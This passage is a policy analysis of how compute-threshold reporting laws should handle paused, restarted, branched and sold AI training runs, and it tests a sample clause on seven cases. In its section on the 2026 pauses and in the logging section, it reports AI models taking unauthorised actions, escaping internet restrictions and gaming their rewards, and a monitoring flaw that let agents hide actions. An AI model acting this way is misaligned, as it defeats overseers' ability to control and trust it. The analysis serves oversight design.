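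Suppose a law requires a report on the last day of each calendar quarter, giving the compute used so far, the chips in use and the safeguards. In the five-month example, training stops on 10 April, resumes on 11 September, passes 10^26 operations on about 28 September and ends on 3 October.

| Duty during the pause | What the developer files while paused | When the regulator learns of the restart |
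|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | A full report on 30 June, with the compute figure from 10 April | 30 September |
| Suspended | Nothing | 30 September |
| Periodic confirmation | A one-line statement on 30 June | 30 September |
| Notices within 15 days of a halt and of a restart | A halt notice by 25 April | By 26 September |

Under the first three duties, the regulator does not learn of the restart until two days after the model passes the threshold. It learns sooner only if the developer must file a restart notice. Confirmations are still useful during a long pause, because without them the regulator cannot tell a developer with nothing to report from one that has stopped filing.

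Even 15 days is slow for a large cluster. With ten times as many chips, the model in the example would pass the threshold less than two days after the restart. A notice sent a few days before the restart would arrive in time however fast the training ran, and the developer can usually send one because it has to reserve the chips in advance.

### Quarterly notices and seven confirmations

The 2024 federal proposal called for quarterly notices covering the next six months, along with confirmations. Under the Federal Register text, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have sent questions after each notice, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. The company would have had 14 days to complete an incomplete filing and seven days to answer follow-up questions.

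The questions had to cover training activities, the results of red-teaming, who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those weights. During a pause, the answers about the weights would have been the most useful, since a thief can copy a checkpoint even when training has stopped.

A company that filed a notice and then had nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters. Suppose training in the example stops on 10 April 2026 and the developer gives up its plan to resume in May. It would send the first confirmation on 15 July 2026 and the seventh on 15 January 2028, 21 months after training stopped. If it revived the plan in between, it would file an ordinary notice, and the count of seven would restart afterwards.

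The proposal described these confirmations in two ways. In the bureau's explanation, companies would affirm that they had no "additions, updates, or changes" since their last report, while under the text of the regulation they would affirm that they had no applicable activities. A developer with a run on hold until the following spring could truthfully make the first statement but perhaps not the second, because it still has a run planned.

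The bureau estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year and expected the rule to apply to at most 15 companies at the time. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each. Companies would presumably have spent most of this time answering questions, since a confirmation is only a short email.

The proposal's main weakness was its fixed filing schedule. A developer could have resumed and finished training before its next notice was due, as in the earlier case of a decision in August. A pause that began and ended between two filing dates would not have appeared in the notices.

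### Notices of halt and restart in clinical trials

Under Article 37 of the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, a sponsor that temporarily halts a trial for reasons unrelated to its benefits and risks, such as a fire at the factory that makes the drug, must notify the authorities within 15 days of the halt and give its reasons. When the trial resumes, the sponsor must report that within 15 days of the restart.

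Article 38 applies when the balance of benefit and risk has changed, for example because patients have developed unexpected liver damage. The sponsor must notify the authorities without undue delay, within 15 days, and describe its follow-up measures. National authorities must also authorise the restart first, because the regulation treats it as a substantial modification. A trial halted under Article 37 legally ends after two years if nobody resumes it.

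If an AI law copied both articles, a developer that paused because it ran out of chips would only have to send two notices, but one that paused because the model behaved dangerously would need approval before restarting on 11 September.

Large training runs stop far more often than clinical trials. If every stop and every restart required a notice, Meta would have had to send 932 notices for the 466 stops in Llama 3's pre-training, so a training law needs a minimum length for the pauses it covers. Stops for safety can also be short. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule for the most urgent alarms from the company's monitoring system. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

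A rule that depends on the reason for a halt also needs someone to check the reason. In a drug trial, the doctors who treat the patients see the side effects and have their own duties to report them. But when an AI company stops training, perhaps nobody outside the company knows why.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused training for safety reasons in 2026, after their models gained unauthorised access to computer systems. Their own accounts show that a general announcement of a "pause" gives little information about which work has stopped.

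| Pause | What stopped | Length | When the company disclosed the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | 18 August, in the same post as the pause |
| OpenAI, largest planned run | One large reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | 1 September |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | 31 August, with some environments still paused |
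| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models | 11 days, by OpenAI's count | 23 October |

OpenAI first paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each workload separately, so some resumed while others waited for changes. When OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, a "significant number" of workloads involving its Astra model were still on hold. OpenAI confirmed in another statement that it had never stopped all its research.

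It is unclear whether the largest run had already begun when OpenAI held it back. On 18 August, the company called it a "planned" run that "remains on hold", but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company "restarted" a run on 28 August that it had previously paused. A notice would describe these cases differently, because a delayed start changes a forecast, while an interrupted run leaves a checkpoint that somebody has to protect. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

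The September pause was broader. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reported it on 27 September. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), OpenAI stopped one training run after an incident on 20 September and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the problem was fixed and tested the system further.

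OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models restarted "11 days" after the pause began. OpenAI stopped the affected run on 20 September, 11 days before training resumed, so the wider pause was probably somewhat shorter than 11 days.

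OpenAI also said it would not resume training the model involved in the incident. It had therefore paused most of its frontier training and abandoned one part. But a promise not to resume training that model does not clearly rule out using its checkpoint to start another, so the promise alone would not justify removing the checkpoint from a regulator's records.

Anthropic stopped some of its reinforcement learning environments, which are the tasks a model attempts and the software that runs and scores them. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, while some environments were waiting for a manual review or better monitoring software. It does not say whether any whole run had stopped. If a run continues on its safer environments, its operation count keeps growing during what the company calls a pause.

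Anthropic also reported two earlier measures that might look like pauses in a log. In February, it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. In April, it froze changes to its production environments for about a month, though this did not necessarily stop any training. During the freeze, staff flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those environments only after fixing them.

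An OpenAI spokesperson said the September pause was not the company's first and probably would not be its last, according to Kommersant's *Axios* (2026).

### What the rules would have required

None of the three sets of rules would have required the companies to report these pauses or restarts as such.

In Europe, the two-week notification duty concerns a model's total compute, so pausing a model that already exceeds the threshold does not trigger it again. Providers of systemic-risk models must also report serious incidents, as the European Commission notes in its guidelines. These reports must cover possible corrective measures, which could include a pause. But an incident is serious under the Act only if it involves harm such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a precautionary pause before any such harm would not appear in a report.

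California requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The definition includes a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or injury. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside an evaluation and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some misbehaviour during training might fit this second description, but the developer would report the incident, not the pause that followed or the date of the restart.

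OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. The framework's risk procedures apply to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and in some cases to internal deployments where a model might get around human oversight. A run that has stopped halfway through training does not clearly fall into either group. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* called for California to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. That change would cover the period in which these pauses happened, but monitoring a model is a different duty from telling the state that training has stopped.

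Under the federal proposal, notices would have been due on 15 July and 15 October. OpenAI's two-week pause, the restart on 28 August, the September pause and the restart on 1 October all fell between those dates. OpenAI would have listed the training under way in its October notice, but would not have had to mention that it had stopped. The bureau could have asked about the pauses in follow-up questions, but only after both had ended.

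A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay Astra. OpenAI also announced on 7 August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model, and its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives transparency as the reason for the announcement. These disclosures suggest that a brief notice does not greatly burden a company of that size. However, a voluntary system lets the company choose what to disclose and when.

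### How reporting duties affect the decision to pause

Pausing already delays a developer's work and costs it money. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. It estimated that the monitoring it now required added about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that the pause could put OpenAI on a different release schedule from Anthropic while both were preparing to go public.

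Requiring approval for a restart would add to these costs. If approval took seven weeks, the 50,000 chips in the example would cost about $106 million at the earlier rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour. The developer would lose less if it could use the chips for other work, but it would also fall behind its competitors. A company considering a two-week pause because of a slight concern would therefore have a good reason to keep training.

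Copying Article 38 would also delay the most candid companies longest, because only developers that give safety as their reason for stopping would need approval. A developer could describe the same stop as maintenance or a change of priorities, and the regulator would have little chance of proving otherwise.

If lawmakers want some restarts to need approval, they could base the requirement on the incident or test result that raised the concern. A developer whose model broke out of its test environment would then need permission to train it further whether or not training had paused, so the developer could not avoid the procedure by continuing to train. The law would have to define clearly which incidents count, and the developer would still be the first to know of them, but companies already have to make similar judgements when they report incidents in California.

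Having no duties also has drawbacks. The public learned of OpenAI's October restart 22 days later. Under a rule like Article 37, a notice would have been due by 16 October, a week before the public found out. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed only afterwards that it had slowed parts of its model development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called Anthropic the second of the leading AI companies to reveal such a pause. If a regulator learns of a pause only after training has resumed, it cannot ask what the developer fixed until more training has already built on the same checkpoint.

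Competition can also make companies reluctant to pause alone. In February 2026, Anthropic removed a commitment to pause training under certain conditions from its safety policy, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stops while others continue without strong safeguards. In August, it called for the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinating its pace. Halt and restart notices could be part of such a mechanism, because a company might be more willing to wait if it knew that its competitors had stopped.

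On balance, requiring a short notice of every long pause and every restart seems better than requiring permission. The notice should be confidential, so that a pause does not immediately affect a share price or reveal a weakness to competitors, and it should impose the same burden whatever the reason for the stop. It needs to include only the date, the compute used so far, the checkpoint concerned and any expected restart date.

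The minimum length of a reportable pause is harder to settle. A 30-day minimum would spare developers from reporting most technical stops, but it would have missed OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses. A seven-day minimum would have covered both, if the law applied to pauses in individual runs and not only to a halt in all of a company's training. Developers would also have to report some waits for a free cluster, but an extra email in those cases does little harm.

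### Records that show a stop or a continuation

The regulator may need to check a developer's notice against its records. If the developer says it resumed from an old checkpoint, the records have to show where the second segment began. If it says it started from scratch, it has to rebut the presumption that it used the old parameters. If it says the run was paused for five months, the records have to show what its chips were doing during that time.

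A cryptographic hash can identify a checkpoint without revealing it. The hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from the file, and changing even one parameter produces a completely different string. The developer could send the regulator the hash on 10 April and keep the file. If an inspector computed the hash of the file loaded on 11 September and got the same string, that file would be identical to the one from 10 April.

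A matching hash doesn't show how much compute went into the checkpoint file or whether a copy continued training elsewhere. Moving a checkpoint to a cluster with a different number of chips may also rearrange the file, which changes the hash even though every parameter stays the same. A rule should therefore require developers to compute the hash from the parameters in a fixed order and number format.

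Training logs typically record the loss, the learning rate and the position in the data at each step, so an inspector can see whether a restarted run continues the earlier loss curve. But a developer could write a false log afterwards. To make this harder, the developer can include the hash of each day's log in the next day's log and send the latest hash to the regulator at intervals. Changing an old entry would then change every later hash, so the hashes would no longer match those the regulator already holds.

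This protects a log only after somebody has written it, so it doesn't help with events that the software failed to record. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found a flaw that AI agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The review concerned the monitoring of agents, but training records also rely on the developer's own software, so a regulator should compare them with records that somebody else keeps.

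Cloud companies hold some of those records. In the example, the first segment takes about 49 million chip-hours, which should appear in the provider's bills. At 40% utilisation, that matches the reported 7×10^25 operations. A developer that owns its data centre has no such bills, but its electricity supplier has meter readings.

Bills and meters are good evidence of a stop only if the chips were idle. If the developer used them for other models, the cluster would have logged about 184 million chip-hours during the 153 days. Secretly adding another 3×10^25 operations to the paused model, enough to bring it to 10^26, would take about 21 million of those chip-hours, or 11%. The total would be the same whichever model the chips had trained, so the regulator would need to know what each job was doing. Even that wouldn't rule out training on a different cluster.

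### Research on verifying training

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a method meant to let a verifier check a training history without repeating the whole run. The developer saves checkpoints at intervals and records the data used between them. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training steps to the next one and compares the result with the saved checkpoint. A dishonest developer should find it hard to invent a long series of checkpoints that all pass.

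Chips round numbers slightly differently, so the verifier has to accept small mismatches. Later papers, including *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang and colleagues, 2023), showed that an attacker can exploit this tolerance to produce records that pass the check without doing the claimed training.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies the idea to government supervision. In his design, each chip's built-in software occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory, and the developer keeps enough information to show which training run produced each snapshot. Governments track who owns the chips so that nobody can build up a large hidden supply. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and ask the developer to explain the snapshots.

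Sampling could work well for the five-month pause. If secret training took up 11% of the cluster's time, a snapshot from a random chip at a random moment would have an 11% chance of catching it, and forty independent snapshots would have about a 99% chance of catching it at least once. This assumes that the chips' records are accurate and that an inspector can tell the secret training from permitted work. Shavit presented a design and a list of problems to solve, not a working system.

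Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed the second part of that design in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). Their term "proof-of-training-data" means a procedure that convinces a verifier which data produced a model. One of their tests relies on the tendency of models to temporarily memorize recent training examples a little better than others. If the developer claims that a checkpoint came just after a certain batch of data, the model should do slightly better on that batch than on comparable data not yet used in training. The developer also commits in advance to the random numbers that determine the order of the data, so it cannot choose a convenient order later.

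In experiments, these checks caught all the attacks known from earlier work on proof-of-learning. They are less reliable at detecting small additions to the training data, such as a few examples that teach the model a hidden behaviour. That weakness matters for safety but not for a compute count, because a few examples add almost no operations. For a paused run, the memory test could help establish whether the first batches after the restart followed the old checkpoint. But the verifier needs the data and the weights, which a developer may be unwilling to give to a government.

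Restarting on different chips makes the training steps harder to repeat exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh had the trainer calculate more precisely than the final result required, round the numbers at fixed points, and record for the verifier how borderline numbers were rounded. This let them reproduce training exactly across three types of Nvidia chip. The larger of their two models had 117 million parameters, while the largest Llama 3 model has about 3,500 times as many, and they did not use the thousands of chips that a frontier run requires.

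At larger scale, an honest developer that resumes on new hardware after a five-month pause may still be unable to match its old results exactly. An inspector would have to repeat some steps on the old chips or accept results within a tolerance, and a tolerance again leaves room for forgery.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches that governments could use if no single method is reliable. They include security features in chips, devices that monitor the chips from outside, and protection for whistleblowers. Someone hiding a run would have to defeat several of them at once. The report warns that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against adversaries.

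A national regulator can start with a simpler check because it can fine a developer for false records and question its staff, powers that countries checking on each other may lack. It could require developers to keep selected checkpoints, the data order and the logs, and could then repeat a small random sample of the training steps. Repeating 0.1% of the training in the example would take about an hour and a half on the original cluster. This could expose a false account of disclosed training, but it would not find training on chips the regulator did not know about. To find that, the regulator would still depend on cloud companies, chip sales records and employees willing to speak.

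## A sample definition tested on seven cases

The clause below is an illustration that combines the parts explained so far. It is not law, and no public body or research group has proposed it. T is the compute threshold, and the other capital letters are time limits.

1. The training compute of a checkpoint is the sum of the compute of every segment of training that led to its parameters. Each segment counts once, whoever performed it and whatever they called it.
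2. The length of a gap between segments, and the reason for it, do not change the sum.
3. A developer that decides on training that will produce a checkpoint with a sum above T must notify the regulator within N days, and in any case before the sum passes T. This does not apply to a developer that starts from parameters someone else has published and adds less than 15% to their sum.
4. The training under one notice is a run. If it stops for P days, the developer must report the halt by the end of the last of those days, confirm every Q days that the pause continues, and report a restart at least R days in advance.
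5. A run ends when the developer declares it finished or abandoned, or after E months without training. The developer must then file a final report within F days. The end of a run stops the duties in paragraph 4 and has no other effect.
6. If anyone trains the parameters further, paragraphs 1 to 3 apply to the full sum, however much time has passed. A developer that transfers a checkpoint must tell the recipient its sum. If the checkpoint belongs to a notified run, the developer must also tell the regulator who received it.
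7. If a developer or its affiliate holds an earlier checkpoint of a similar model, the regulator presumes that later training started from it unless the developer proves otherwise. The developer must also prove that any segment it leaves out did not lead to the final parameters. If it cannot give a reasonable estimate of a checkpoint's sum, the regulator presumes that the sum exceeds T.

Paragraphs 1 and 2 set out the ancestry count and contain no time limits. A badly chosen time limit elsewhere in the definition may therefore cause needless paperwork or a late report, but it cannot bring a model's counted compute below the threshold.

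| Limit | Value in the cases | Reason for a shorter value | Reason for a longer value |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, notice after a decision | 14 days | A large cluster can pass T within days of a restart | The developer needs time to estimate the total and settle its plan |
| P, shortest reportable pause | 7 days | Some safety pauses last only a few days | Maintenance and waits for chips would produce fewer reports |
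| Q, interval between confirmations | 90 days | The regulator notices sooner if a developer stops filing | Most confirmations contain no news |
| R, warning before a restart | 3 days | Developers may not know earlier when chips will be free | The regulator has more time to ask what has changed |
| E, idle time that ends a run | 12 months | Old plans go out of date quickly | A developer with a real plan need not close and reopen its run |
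| F, final report | 30 days | The staff and logs are still at hand | Adding up work on several clusters takes time |

The clause also needs an annex on measurement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's 2024 proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, would count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Chips often perform both in one step, so without such a rule a developer might count them as one and report 5.5×10^25 operations instead of 1.1×10^26.

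Adding up segments is already feasible. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of language models, uses the European Commission's hardware formula to calculate training compute for each stage. During each reinforcement learning stage, 32 additional chips ran a model that scored the answers, and the developers counted these chips separately. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train such scoring models, but its list doesn't mention the compute used to run them, so the annex would also have to specify whether that compute counts.

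### The seven results

The cases use a threshold of 10^26 operations and the 50,000-chip cluster from the five-month example. The table compares the clause with two simpler rules. The single-run rule counts all training between a deliberate start and the next deliberate stop, so a hardware failure does not end the run. This is only one possible reading of the federal proposal. The 90-day rule adds up all the compute one developer uses for training in a project until 90 days pass without training.

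| Case | Result under the clause | Deciding paragraphs | Single-run rule | 90-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-hour hardware failure | 1.1×10^26; notice, no halt report | 1, 4 | 1.1×10^26; covered | 1.1×10^26; covered |
| Two-week safety pause | 1.1×10^26; notice, halt and restart reports | 2, 4 | 7×10^25 and 4×10^25; not covered | 1.1×10^26; covered |
| Five-month example | 1.1×10^26; notice, with pause reports if planned from the start | 1, 2, 3 | 7×10^25 and 4×10^25; not covered | 7×10^25 and 4×10^25; not covered |
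| Two branches from one checkpoint | 1.1×10^26 for A, notice; 8×10^25 for B, no notice | 1 | 6×10^25, 5×10^25 and 2×10^25; not covered | 1.3×10^26; whole project covered |
| Weights reused after three years | 1.1×10^26; new notice | 5, 6 | 7×10^25 and 4×10^25; not covered | 7×10^25 and 4×10^25; not covered |
| Half-trained checkpoint sold | 1.1×10^26; buyer gives notice | 1, 6 | 7×10^25 and 4×10^25; not covered | 7×10^25 and 4×10^25; not covered |
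| Restart from random weights | 9×10^25; no notice if the developer proves the fresh start | 1, 7 | 7×10^25 and 9×10^25; not covered | 1.6×10^26; covered |

### Stops of three hours, two weeks and five months

In the first case, a chip fails on day 30 of a 64-day run. Three hours later, training resumes from a checkpoint saved 15 minutes before the failure. The developer repeats those 15 minutes of work. The lost work, less than 0.02% of the total, does not count because it is not training "that led to its parameters". *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) also excludes work discarded after restarts from its compute estimates. The developer files no halt report because three hours is well below P.

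In the second case, the developer stops on 10 April because of a worrying test result and resumes on 24 April. Under paragraph 2, neither the length of the pause nor the reason for it affects the sum. Under paragraph 4, the halt report is due by 17 April and the restart report by 21 April. The regulator therefore has at least a week to ask what the developer has fixed, but cannot forbid the restart. Under the single-run rule, the pause would split the training into two runs below the threshold, and any developer could get the same result by stopping for an afternoon. The 90-day rule counts the compute correctly but would need a separate provision for reporting the pause.

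A pause is reportable only if all training under the notice stops. A developer that suspends just its riskiest reinforcement learning tasks, as Anthropic did in 2026, would have nothing to report under paragraph 4.

In the five-month example, the developer's filings depend on its original plan. If it intended from the start to reach 1.1×10^26, it must give notice before training passes T, report the halt by 17 April, confirm the pause by 16 July and report the restart by 8 September. If it planned to stop at 7×10^25 and decides on 3 August to continue, it had no notified run in the spring, so paragraph 4 does not apply. Its first notice is due by 17 August under the words "decides on training", more than three weeks before the restart.

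Both simpler rules miss this model.

### Branches and a fresh start

The fourth case reuses the earlier example of models A and B, which share a trunk of 6×10^25 operations. Under paragraph 1, each model's total is the trunk plus its own branch, so only A needs a notice.

Under the single-run rule, the result depends on how the developer operates its software. If the developer stops the trunk and launches two branches, no run exceeds 6×10^25. If it lets the trunk continue into A and launches only B from a copy, A counts as a single run of 1.1×10^26.

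The 90-day rule covers both models because it adds up compute across the whole project. Researchers sometimes report such totals. *Piccolo* (2026), a paper on training decision models, gives a total for 647 training attempts, which took about 6,300 chip-hours, or at most 2.8×10^21 operations if the chips always ran at the reference peak speed. No single model received all of that training.

In the seventh case, a developer finds after 7×10^25 operations that faulty chips have damaged the model's parameters. The developer restarts from random parameters with the same code and data, and trains for 9×10^25 operations. The first attempt did not contribute to the new parameters, so the total under the sample definition is 9×10^25. The 90-day rule would add the two attempts if the second began within 90 days, giving 1.6×10^26, although only 9×10^25 operations went into training the final model.

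Paragraph 7 requires the developer to prove the fresh start because it still holds a similar checkpoint. This is fairly easy if the developer kept its logs. An untrained language model gives every token roughly the same probability, so its loss starts near the natural logarithm of the number of tokens in its vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that is about 11.8, far above the loss of a model that has had months of training. An inspector can also recreate the random parameters from the recorded settings and repeat the first few steps. A sudden fall in the loss later would suggest that the developer had loaded the old checkpoint.

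The presumption includes affiliates so that a developer cannot avoid it by leaving the old checkpoint with a subsidiary. *California SB 53* (2025) defines an affiliate as anyone who controls a company, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it, and the clause could borrow that definition.

### Old and sold checkpoints

In the fifth case, a developer that had given notice of a run of 1.1×10^26 operations stops at 7×10^25 on 10 April 2026 and declares the run abandoned on 11 May. The run ends that day under paragraph 5, and the final report is due by 10 June. Without the declaration, the run would have ended on 10 April 2027. In May 2029 the developer decides to train the old checkpoint for another 4×10^25 operations. The earlier operations still count because the end of the run has "no other effect", so the total is 1.1×10^26 and a new notice is due within two weeks of the decision.

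In the sixth case, a developer sells a checkpoint trained with 7×10^25 operations during the five-month pause, and an unrelated buyer trains it with another 4×10^25. The buyer's total is 1.1×10^26 because the definition counts training "whoever performed it". The buyer must give the notice because it decides on the further training. If the buyer says it never received the seller's figure, the presumption in paragraph 7 applies.

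If a customer instead pays for further training but never receives the weights, the clause doesn't settle whether the customer or the original company is the developer. The European Commission treats control over the weights as a potentially important factor in such cases, and the clause could use the same test. The clause could also let a buyer report the full compute total without explaining training it did not carry out. The Commission's guidelines similarly require a company that becomes a provider by modifying a model to describe only its own modification in the ordinary technical documentation.

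### Cases the clause decides badly

Some of these results depend on choices that another drafter could reasonably make differently. For instance, the clause treats branches as separate models, so two branches can each stay below T even if the whole project exceeds it. That result would be hard to defend if the developer released both branches for use as a pair.

The definition also settles the reuse of old weights by stipulation. By 2029 a model with 1.1×10^26 operations may be far behind the frontier, and the regulator might learn little from a notice about it. The better remedy is to raise T for all models.

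The clause fails more seriously on distillation. In the seventh case, the developer could use an undamaged checkpoint from the first attempt as a teacher for the new model, and the sum would remain 9×10^25 plus whatever the annex counts for generating the teacher's outputs. Like any strict ancestry count, the clause also overcounts when a developer copies only a small component of an old model.

The exemption for published parameters leaves the same gap as the 15% rule, because an outsider can take a model just past T without anyone having to give notice. Removing the exemption would close it, but then anyone who fine-tuned a published model above T on a single machine would have to notify the regulator.

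The definition would require needless reports for models that keep changing after release. A developer that trained its released model for one day a month would have to report a halt and a restart every month if it kept the run open, or file a new notice each time if it declared the run finished. Limiting paragraph 4 to the period before release would remove these reports, but it would also remove any reports of a safety pause in later training.

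### A duty on the whole company

The clause needs seven paragraphs, six time limits and an annex, and still leaves cases undecided. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers can answer questions such as how to count restarts. But they object that each question has many conceivable answers, that the law must clearly state which one it adopts, and that training methods are changing quickly. A more precise clause is also more likely to need amending. They also object that training compute may no longer be worth measuring so carefully, because a model's abilities now also depend on how much compute it uses when answering.

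SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law covers it, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. The sample clause does well on the first criterion, because the developer adds planned compute to a known sum. It is not simple, and outsiders can verify only part of the result.

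Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a duty that applies to the whole company. It would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered developer might have to regularly disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in models it was "training, storing, or deploying", including paused or abandoned checkpoints.

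The drawback is that a developer could pass T several times over without being covered. At the earlier rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour, $1 billion buys about 7.9×10^26 operations at 40% utilisation, almost eight times T, though salaries and experiments would use up part of the budget. Lawmakers could choose a figure below $1 billion, but they would still have to define which research counts, and some disputes would be about company accounts instead of training logs. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a duty of this kind may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier. They are less worried about companies dividing their spending among subsidiaries, because courts already have ways to look through such arrangements and there are few frontier developers to watch.

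A reporting duty can also depend on hardware. The U.S. Department of Commerce would have required reports from anyone acquiring a networked cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, regardless of what the cluster was training. The cluster in the example peaks at about 4.9×10^19, so it would not have met this threshold, but a cluster with slightly more than twice as many chips would have. Lawfare describes another developer-wide approach, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers. Such a body could adjust limits like P and E without waiting for a legislature.

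The most promising simplification is a hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention, in which the law would cover a company once it had trained one model with more than 10^26 operations. The regulator would then need the count only to determine when a developer first crosses that threshold. Paragraphs 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 would remain for this, and regular company-wide disclosures could replace paragraphs 4 and 5, which would remove five of the six time limits. But the regulator might not hear about a two-week safety pause until training had resumed, unless the law kept a separate duty to report halts and restarts.
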